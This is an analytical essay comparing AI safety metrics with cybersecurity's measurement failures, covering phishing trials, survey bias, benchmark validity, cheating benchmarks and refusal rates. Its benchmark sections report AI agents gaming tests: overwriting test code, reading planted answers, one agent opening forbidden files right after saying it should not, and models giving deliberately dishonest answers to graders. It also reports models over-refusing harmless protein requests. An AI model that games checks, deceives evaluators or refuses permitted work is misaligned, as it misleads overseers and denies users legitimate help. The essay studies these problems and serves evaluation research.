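# Whether AI safety metrics will repeat cybersecurity's measurement failures

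## How cybersecurity came to count activity instead of harm

Developers, governments and outside researchers use AI safety metrics to judge how likely an AI system is to cause harm and whether the precautions against that harm work. These metrics include a model's score on a fixed set of test questions, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and the number of incidents in a public database. Most of them are only a few years old. People in cybersecurity have used similar metrics for decades, and some of those in charge admit that they still cannot tell whether their defences reduce harm.

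In March 2023 the White House published a National Cybersecurity Strategy, and in July the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress had created to lead such work, followed it with a plan of 69 initiatives. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked how anyone would tell whether the strategy was working. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that the director's staff proposed to track the percentage of initiatives that agencies finished on time. Agencies had finished ten of the eleven due by the end of fiscal year 2023. The staff agreed that measures of results would be valuable, but said such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

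GAO offered the Treasury's ransomware data as a counterexample. The Treasury already collects the number and dollar value of ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, and the total for 2021 was about $886 million. If the government's campaign against ransomware works, figures like these should fall. The director's office accepted GAO's recommendation to develop such measures and has been working on it since, but GAO still lists it as open. In its latest entry, from August 2025, GAO reported that officials expected to resolve it with the 2026 update of their plan.

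### How secure, and how much harm

The ransomware figure was the best of GAO's suggestions. The auditors also proposed counting the alerts that agencies write from incident reports, and tracking the number and speed of government operations against criminal networks. Stewart Scott, who works on cyber policy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected in *Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity* (2024) that such counts do not measure outcomes either. He thinks both sides of the dispute had confused how secure the system is with how much harm is happening.

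An answer to the question about harm is an outcome measure, which measures harm that happened, such as money lost, people injured, records stolen or hours that a hospital ran at reduced capacity. An answer to the question about security describes attributes, which are properties of the system or its defences that people believe affect harm. Examples include the number of unpatched machines and the share of users with two-factor login, who need a code from a phone as well as a password.

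Attributes are useful to know only to the extent that somebody has tested their link to harm. Scott compares cybersecurity with central banking. The Federal Reserve watches interest rates because economists have studied how they affect inflation, which is the outcome it has to control. Cybersecurity has no equivalent. More two-factor login very probably means fewer break-ins, but nobody knows how many fewer, or whether adoption has to pass some threshold before it makes a real difference. If there is one, money spent without reaching it would be wasted, and nobody can locate it without outcome data. The link also changes over time, because attackers look for ways around whatever defenders install.

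An activity proxy, which is a count of safety or security work used in place of an outcome measure, is even further removed from harm. The on-time completion of 69 initiatives is a pure example, because agencies could finish all of them without changing any attribute of American networks.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or emails opened. A base rate is how often an event occurs per unit of exposure. One example is road deaths per mile driven, which, unlike the total number of deaths, lets a reader compare a crowded country with a sparsely populated one.

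### Training staff against phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password. Companies train staff against them by sending fake ones. Anyone who clicks sees a web page that explains the mistake, a method the industry calls embedded training, and the software logs the click. A security team can use those logs to report how many people it has trained (an activity proxy) and what share of staff clicked (an attribute of the workforce), but neither figure measures what the company lost to real phishing.

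For years the case for training employees with fake phishing emails rested largely on laboratory studies and before-and-after comparisons. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of them, chosen at random, were shown a training page if they fell for one. In that half, 801 people (roughly 11%) clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 (roughly 9%) in the other half. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was looking after them. They limit the finding to this form of training, in which reading the page was optional.

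The same experiment found that a short warning at the top of the fake emails did reduce clicks. The third of employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while another third, who saw the warning, clicked 1,427 times. The experiment could therefore detect a useful defence, which makes its result on training harder to dismiss.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Four groups got different versions of the lesson when they clicked, and the control group got an ordinary error page. Over eight months, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a difference that was statistically significant but very small in practice. More than half of the training sessions ended within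 ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions.

The click rate depended on the choice of email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. If a security team sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate will fall from 31% to 2% even if employees have learned nothing, and the team will report that training works. The team can detect this mistake only by sending the same emails at the same time to an untrained group, which Ho and colleagues observe that organisations and researchers rarely include.

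The hospital system also required every employee to take a security course once a year, and in an average month 83.7% were up to date. But how recently employees had taken the course was not significantly related to whether they clicked.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group for a year. Employees who clicked had to complete a lesson before going back to work. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, which the researchers report as a 52% reduction. They may be right that making training mandatory explains the difference, since Lain and colleagues had tested only voluntary training. But they describe no untrained comparison group, and success rates for their 31 emails ranged from zero to 36%,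 so, as with the vacation-policy email, the result may depend on which emails were sent. They also report that about 70% of the people who clicked once never clicked again. But at the study's overall success rate of 5.1%, a person who learned nothing and had seven more emails to come would avoid a second click about 69% of the time.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by Lain and others, reported an intermediate result. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again, so the training may work mostly as a reminder.

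Part of the trouble is that the logs are easy to misread. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Everyone who clicked was shown a lesson. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for people who had not. Clicking and seeing the lesson could have made them worse, or some people could simply be more prone to click. One standard statistical method suggested that clicking and seeing the lesson cut the chance of the next click by almost nine percentage points. A security team would read that as success, but the researchers identify it as an artefact. Another method suggested a rise of nearly twelve points on the same logs. After correcting for who gets the lesson and for stable differences between people, the researchers estimated a rise of between 1.4 and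 7.1 points. That range is for the click and the lesson combined, so it does not isolate the effect of the training. With some designs of the lesson page, the combined effect was close to zero.

On balance, the randomised evidence suggests that a voluntary web page does very little, and it does not settle whether mandatory training works. All of these studies measure clicks rather than harm. Estimating harm from clicks requires knowing how much harm begins with phishing, and the literature also disagrees on that. Ho and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 16% of breaches, while Tóth and colleagues cite a US government fact sheet that puts it above 90% of successful attacks. The two figures may count different things, but a hospital could not use either to work out how many breaches a 1.7-point improvement prevents.

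The freedom to pick the email also illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people turn it into a target. A security chief whose bonus depends on the click rate can lower it without falsifying anything, by sending the password email instead of the vacation one. Attackers also make cybersecurity measures less useful by adapting to defenses. As two-factor login spreads, they put more effort into getting around it, so the adoption rate can keep rising while it becomes a less reliable indicator of harm.

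### One liar and a billion dollars

The natural alternative is to ask people what they lost. Surveys supply much of what is known about cybercrime losses, and companies with something to sell supply many of the other figures in circulation. (Tóth and colleagues took their industry benchmark, a 4.1% click rate, from a company that sells phishing training.)

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, explained why the surveys go wrong, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2012) in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*. If a survey asks 5,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 40,000 people. A single person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 therefore adds $1 billion to the national estimate.

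In an opinion poll, errors in one direction tend to offset errors in the other. Florêncio and Herley show in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why this doesn't happen in surveys of cybercrime losses. Nobody can report a loss below zero, but people can exaggerate a loss without limit, so no answer can offset a large overstatement. Sex surveys have the same problem. Men report between three and nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the gap comes from a small fraction of men who claim enormous numbers of partners.

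Losses are also very concentrated. Florêncio and Herley model this with a Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction P of people holds a share W of the total:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The distribution becomes more unequal as α approaches 2. An α of 2.32 fits American household wealth and gives the top 1% about a third of the total. Phishing losses look more concentrated. A 2007 survey by Gartner, a market research company, found a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857, and a Pareto distribution with that skew puts 59% of the losses on the top 1% of victims. Most of the national estimate then depends on a handful of survey answers that nobody has verified.

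Surveys are even less reliable when the crime is rare. If one person in a thousand is a real victim and one in five hundred makes up a claim, most of the reports are false, and a bigger sample does not help because it brings in more of both. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft excluded two answers that did not hold up. Including them would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion, to about three times its size. Most cybercrime surveys do not publish the median, so outsiders cannot see how much of the total comes from a few answers.

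The total could be billions too low as well as billions too high, because victims of fraud are often embarrassed and may hide their losses. Florêncio and Herley therefore go too far when they write that the bias always runs upward. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that the errors cancel, because a victim who hides a $25,000 loss offsets a liar who invents one. But a victim can hide no more than they actually lost, and the two errors balance only if the survey happens to include a victim who hid a loss of the right size.

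### Attacks per what?

Scott gives two examples of numbers to distrust. In 2018 the Pentagon was stopping 36 million malicious emails a day, and Microsoft has advertised that its customers face 300 million attacks a day. Scott suspects that many of the attacks Microsoft counted were automated scans and phishing emails.

A company might block 10 million attacks one year and 20 million the next. If it tripled its number of accounts in the meantime, blocked attacks per account fell by a third. If it bought a better filter, it may be detecting attacks that it used to miss. If criminals switched to cheaper automated tools, they may be making twice as many attempts, each half as dangerous. The count is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different response. The count also includes only attacks that failed, so it doesn't measure harm.

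Counts of successful attacks are of limited use without the number of potential victims. GAO cites an annual report from Verizon, the telecoms company, which in 2023 analysed 16,312 security incidents and confirmed 5,199 of them, about a third, as data breaches. Calculating the chance that a given company suffers a breach in a given year would also require the number of companies at risk, including those that had no incidents. The Treasury's $886 million ransomware total has the same gap. It measures outcomes, which makes it much more useful than the cyber director's count of 69 initiatives, but it will rise if more businesses go online or more victims come forward, even if ransomware is no more dangerous to any one business.

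Changes in exposure can also distort a rate if the denominator doesn't account for them. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, the lowest monthly click rate, 2.8%, came in August. About a quarter of the staff were away in any given week of the summer holidays, and almost everyone was away for one week in August. Clicks per email sent fell partly because fewer people were there to open the emails. Clicks per email opened would have been a better measure.

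### Defences that nobody can argue out

Better data would fix much of this, but it would not by itself remove a logical problem that Herley (2016) describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because even after ten years without a break-in, one could happen tomorrow.

Claims that a security precaution is necessary cannot be refuted. For example, to refute the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be safe, someone would have to identify a shorter password that is safe. But "safe" here means that nobody will ever guess it, which no one can know in advance. Herley has used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and by his own argument this does not refute the claim. A single break-in, however, can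 refute a claim that a precaution is enough.

New evidence can therefore justify adding a defence to the list but never removing one. Lists of recommended measures grow, and an organisation that cannot afford all of them has no empirical way to rank them. This partly explains why the field ended up counting work. If every item on the list counts as necessary and none can be shown to be useless, the share of items completed starts to look like a measure of safety.

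A prediction that a defence will fail can be tested if it names a period. "This password will be guessed within a year" can be proved wrong, but without the time limit the prediction could always come true later. The phishing trials compared how often two groups failed over a fixed number of months, which allowed them to find that a widely recommended precaution had almost no effect. A failure rate over a stated period and a stated exposure can't prove a system secure, but it can show that one defence is better than another. The cyber director's office had no such comparison.

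AI safety has its own numbers, and five of them have close relatives in cybersecurity:

- Safety benchmark scores grade a model on a fixed set of test inputs, much as a phishing simulation grades staff on a set of fake emails.
- Refusal rates give the share of harmful test requests that a model declines; the nearest cyber relative is the exploit-prediction score, an estimate of how likely attackers are to use a given software flaw.
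- Red-team findings report what testers achieve when they try to make a model misbehave, as penetration testers do when a client pays them to break into its network.
- Developer scorecards grade AI companies on their safety practices, like the security ratings that some firms sell about the defences of others.
- Incident counts tally harms that involve AI, as a US reporting rule would do for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

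## Safety benchmark scores

The hospital system in San Diego could have raised or lowered its staff's click rate by choosing a different simulated phishing email. A safety benchmark gives every model the same test inputs, so anyone can quickly compare two models. Few security teams have click rates that can be compared this way. Whether the model with the better score will do less harm depends on how the benchmark's designers turned an idea of harm into a number.

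Benchmark developers choose a concept of harm, write test inputs to represent it, collect a model's responses, have a grader mark them, and combine the marks into a score. For example, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built *Fortress* to test whether models would help people who threaten national security or public safety. It covers three areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; political violence and terrorism; and financial and other crime. Experts wrote just over a thousand malicious prompts, and a panel of language models marks each response against a rubric specific to the prompt. Scale AI combines the marks into an "Average Risk Score" and ranks the models by it. Despite its name, the score measures how readily a model produces harmful text. Estimating how much harm would follow is a separate task.

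In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against the standards of safety engineering and found weaknesses at each of these steps. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

### From a concept of harm to a score

Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or another outside standard. Fortress, for example, draws on American and international law for its prompts. Without such a standard, two teams can both publish a "safety" score and mean different things by it.

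Yu and colleagues also found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) cover only known risks, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new variants of a familiar risk. Five cover problems that are well documented in machine learning but that safety testers tend to ignore, such as the drop in performance on data unlike a model's training data. Only two could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

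The 81% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a fixed test has to specify what it looks for. Carmakers learn a lot from crash tests that cover only known kinds of crash. Problems arise when people treat a benchmark score as a measure of safety in general. Stating what the benchmark leaves out would help prevent this, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do so.

Test inputs often poorly represent the situations in which harm might occur. In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model answers only one message, although many harmful conversations develop over several turns. Small changes in wording can also change the results a great deal. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to carry out a task) has a safe tool that keeps failing and a dangerous one that works. When the researchers gave the dangerous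 tool a harmless-sounding name, the share of cases in which the model used it rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 12.2% to 47.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers had told the models that the tool had the same bad consequences under either name. Both models are now old, but testers still face the same problem, because nothing in the test determines which of the two rates to publish.

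Fixed inputs also leak. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then do well from memory. This is called contamination. To guard against it, Scale AI publishes 500 of its prompts and keeps a private set. An agent with web access can also look up the answers. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an estimate that such agents find the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. It also describes an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), the agent had searched for a published solution or overwritten the tests. A few per cent will not change the overall results much, but it can easily decide which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

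A model's responses vary from run to run, and its score also depends on which prompts are used. A model that fails 5 of 100 prompts could fail 2 or 9 of another hundred written in the same way. Almost all of the benchmarks (198) acknowledge some kind of uncertainty, but Yu and colleagues found that most do so in a disclaimer. Without a margin of error, readers cannot tell a small improvement from noise.

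Most benchmarks are too large for people to grade by hand, so language models often do it. To demonstrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and compared the automated grader with an expert on 30 responses. The two agreed exactly on 77%. With so few responses, the true rate of agreement could be below 60% or as high as 90%. They disagreed mainly where the expert saw an unstated meaning, and such meanings may matter most when a teenager is suicidal.

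Dishonest answers can also mislead a grader. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues found in *Strategic Dishonesty can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) that some leading models develop a preference for dishonest answers to malicious requests, even when they have other options, such as refusing. Suppose a model responds to a request for a poison with a confident recipe that does not work. A grader that cannot check the chemistry will record a dangerous answer, and the model will look less safe than it is.

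The last step discards the most information. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, so an insulting joke and a working plan for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those cite earlier research, industry standards or a usage policy to justify their scale. The other 22 scales rely on their creators' judgement or on labels from a language model, or have no stated justification. Cybersecurity is ahead here, since it at least has a common severity scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

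Even a well-made safety score does not measure outcomes. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the two are related. As an example, they roughly estimate what a medium-sized platform might pay each year because its model reproduces copyrighted text. The benchmark provides a failure rate of 0.6%, but the estimate also depends on how often users make such requests, how often a failure leads to a legal claim, how many queries the platform handles, and how much a claim costs. The result is around $10,000 a year. With the same benchmark score, it would be a hundred or a thousand times larger for a very large platform or a very expensive kind of claim.

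Their mental-health benchmark illustrates the same point with current models. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers put the potential harm from Sol about 14 times higher, because they estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of the teenage users and Claude 3%. These figures are estimates of exposure, and no one counted injured teenagers. They still show why a ranking by failure rate can differ greatly from a ranking by harm.

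### Scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, found a way to check one threat to it. They suspected that many "safety" scores measured how capable a model was. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is named after this practice.

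They began with 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results of each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. That one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. A model's position along it is its capabilities score:

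Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the table of rescaled results, with one row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% if they put the models in the same order, zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers did the same with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

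Two of the benchmarks are meant to test alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions. Its scores correlated 78.7% with capabilities and 79.8% with compute. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the correlations were 62.1% and 61.5%. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench looks like another test of ability.

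This is a problem for anyone who cites such scores as evidence of safety, but it does not apply to every safety benchmark. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers, so a high correlation is not very surprising. The 26 models also ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Almost any test that involves understanding a question will separate the top from the bottom of that range, but the correlation may be much weaker among the few leading models that a buyer or regulator has to choose between. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues note, because random scores would also have a low correlation with ability.

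Newer tests of AI agents suggest that the relationship is reversed for some traits. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also from the Center for AI Safety, measured how often agents cheat on assignments. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less often than three of their successors on four matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found.

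That conclusion rests mostly on Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated about 14% of the time across the four tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 85%. GPT-5 averaged 56%, slightly below the roughly 60% for OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra, and on the creative writing task GPT-5 was worse, at 95% to Astra's 35%. Sehwag and Siegel found something similar in their test of dangerous tools, where the capable Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful option under pressure 79% of the time and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B 75.2%. More ability did not make either family safer on these measures, so the 2024 finding holds only for some traits. Ren and colleagues concluded from it that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, which is still good advice.

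### Two benchmarks of cheating

Reward hacking, also called reward gaming, is when an AI system gets a high score on a task without doing the work that the score was supposed to measure. Two organisations have published rates for what is nominally this same trait in AI agents, so their results can be compared. A disagreement would suggest that at least one of the measurements is wrong.

CheatBench has ten categories of task. Nearly all of them combine an assignment that implies honest work, a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken from what the picture shows. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but the grader records a cheat if it tries to read the second file. In another task,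 Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and went looking for a colleague's work. It wrote that using the colleague's designs would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at them, but it opened the file with its next command.

The other source is the Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. As iAfrica reported, drawing on TechCrunch, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the one for reward hacking has 25 scenarios. Three models appear in both rankings:

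| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 75% | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 78% | 51% |

Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models on both tests, and a buyer could reasonably act on that. The tests rank the other two differently and also give different cheating rates. CheatBench's rate is nearly three times Gray Swan's for Opus 5.5 and one and a half times Gray Swan's for Grok. Three models are too few to calculate a useful correlation between the tests.

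The gap is much larger for OpenAI's flagship, at 47% for GPT-6 Astra on CheatBench and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, the tests may differ, or both. One failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so to get 0.8%, Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or scored them on a finer scale than pass or fail. Repetition makes the rate more precise for those 25 scenarios but doesn't add new ones.

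Part of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of cheating. Phan and colleagues count failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also count sycophancy, the tendency to shift an estimate towards what the user seems to want, which many people would not call cheating. They often judge models against an expectation that the assignment implies but does not state. They argue that employers do not list every forbidden act, and that an explicit ban would turn the test into one of following instructions. Most of Opus 5.5's score comes from mathematics, where they counted it as cheating 62% of the time, usually because it had opened a planted archive with a claimed proof. Without that category its average would be 5.6%, close to Gray Swan's figure, so someone who thinks a mathematician may look at a claimed proof would call the two results nearly identical.

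Other benchmarks define cheating differently. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut that improves an agent's results on the public part of a dataset but is missing from a hidden part, and infers reward hacking from the gap between the two results. An agent that looked for a shortcut but failed to use it would pass. Britain's AI Security Institute counts rule violations in hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. None of these definitions is unreasonable, but "cheating rate" means a different quantity under each one.

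A task's wording and the software used to run the model affect scores as much as definitions do. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task, asking the agent to show its ability against "other players" instead of beating the best chess programs. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating too, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. They also swapped the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands. On the same tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. That 55-point difference is larger than any gap between the two tests in the table above.

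The published rate is therefore a rough guide at best for a company choosing a model. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that customers can sometimes manage the problem with simple instructions such as "Do your own work" (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*). A company that gives such instructions may see less cheating than CheatBench found, while one that connects the model to its own software may see more. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted. Herley's asymmetry applies here too, since a test can show that an agent cheats but can never show that it doesn't.

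### Software security in 1998

In *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group co-founded by the software security author Gary McGraw, compares AI security today with software security in 1998. The software security industry then concentrated on buffer overflows, a common programming flaw, and on penetration testing. AI security now concentrates on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model will read, and on red-teaming. In both cases, people test from the outside for known kinds of failure and learn little about how the system was designed.

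The institute's main evidence against benchmarks comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who showed that they could get nearly perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. *Every Model Cheats* describes how they did it for SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent real bug reports from software projects and runs tests to check whether it has fixed the bugs. The Berkeley agent scored 100% by adding a few lines to the program that runs the tests, so that every test reported a pass.

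These benchmarks measured ability, and the researchers set out to break them, so the result does not prove that any published score was false. But safety benchmarks for agents depend on the same kind of infrastructure, and ordinary agents find such shortcuts without a researcher's help. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, report that their centre and other evaluators have found agents using their tools to cheat. In CheatBench's software tasks, the project's history contains the official fix. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for it in 68% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The effect of cheating on a ranking therefore depends on the model, and evaluators cannot correct for it without reading the logs.

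The Berryville comparison is more persuasive about the weakness of the tests than about the remedy. The institute says that over the past thirty years, software security moved from penetration testing to inspecting code and system design, and finally to process standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model. It expects that a similar move would probably work for AI. But a process standard is an activity proxy, because it records what a company does to make its software secure. If AI developers followed that path, they would replace a doubtful measure of how a model behaves with a record of their own efforts. The institute accepts that neither approach directly measures how secure a system is.

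AI testers also have an advantage that penetration testers in 1998 lacked. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence or one tool, and see what difference it makes. This method revealed many of the defects described above.

### Does a public ranking make models safer?

Gray Swan's main argument for public scores is their effect on developers. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". As iAfrica notes, most public data on the safety of models comes from the developers' own tests, so buyers have little else to compare them with. Kolter is thinking particularly of companies that download an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy and run) and host it themselves, without the safeguards a developer would add to its own service. Phan and colleagues similarly hope that CheatBench will turn attempts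 to reduce cheating into measurable progress.

Safety rankings could plausibly put pressure on developers. Developers compete hard on benchmarks of ability, and safety staff can show their managers a ranking that embarrasses the company. If a benchmark can reliably separate a model that cheats 5% of the time from one that cheats 60% of the time, it can shame the second developer even if it measures neither rate accurately.

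There is some evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating rates from one model to the next. In the first CheatBench results, which Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported on 22 September, the best model cheated 48.2% of the time. The CheatBench paper, from the same month, includes Claude Opus 5.5 at 11.2%. On the nine categories that do not involve sycophancy, Opus 5.5 averages about 11%, compared with 48.8% for Opus 5. This improvement cannot have been a response to the ranking, which had been public for only days. Anthropic had other reasons to act, including incidents that year in which agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems.

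It is also unclear how far such improvements carry over to unpublished tasks. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the official fix in the software tasks, the kind of test on which reward hacking has had the most attention, but it cheated every time in creative writing and in professional tasks such as preparing documents for a client. OpenAI may have trained out the cheating only where it was getting attention, but the older GPT-5 also never looked for the fix in the software tasks, so the difference may have another cause.

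Independent evaluation helps if the evaluator really is independent. Cybersecurity's statistics suffered because many came from companies with something to sell, and Gray Swan is also a company. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. However, it has also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose chips and models are among the products that buyers would want to compare. The partnership does not seem to have led to favourable treatment so far, since the tracker ranks an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 94.3%.

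A better test of the "race to the top" would check whether models that improve on CheatBench or on Gray Swan's scenarios also cheat less when working for paying customers. Developers could run this test because they hold the logs of that work. If the models do cheat less there, the benchmark would have the tested link to outcomes that Scott found missing from cybersecurity's attributes. If cheating falls only on the benchmarks, developers will have learned to pass them, much as a security chief can learn to improve a click rate by choosing which email to send.

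## Refusal rates and how often harmful requests occur

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Testers write or collect requests for things like weapon designs and scam letters, then send them to the model and count the refusals.

That figure describes how the model responded to those particular requests. If the testers had disguised them as homework questions, the rate would probably have been lower. Neither rate shows how many people make such requests, what they do with the answers, or whether anyone gets hurt, so the link between refusal rates and harm needs testing.

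### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to grade a response is to search it for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that request". This suits older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary the wording of their refusals more, so many researchers use another language model to judge the responses.

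An answer that gives some of what the user wanted could count as either compliance or refusal, depending on the judge's instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tells its judge to count partial help with harmful details as compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) lists "partial compliance" as one of four kinds of refusal, but uses the term for a vague answer with nothing usable in it.

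Some responses cause harm even though they contain a refusal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials in which a model had access to a protected value and faced an adversarial task. The model leaked the value in 52 of its final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the value while declining to reveal it. A refusal rate would count all 27 as successes. The grading rules in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) would catch such cases because they include separate checks for whether the model started to hand over the content before declining and how much of the request the whole response fulfils.

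### Refusing harmless requests

A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it sounds dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of "how to kill a Python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell harmless biology requests from dangerous ones. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated germ. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models available in May 2026. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

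| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Refused, all requests | Gap between first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 23.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 13.2 points |

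Kimi has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models because it refuses almost everything. Grok refuses half as often and is the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus's refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 4.7, which a developer could present as progress on safety. Nearly all of the rise came from refusing more harmless requests, since Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the most dangerous group.

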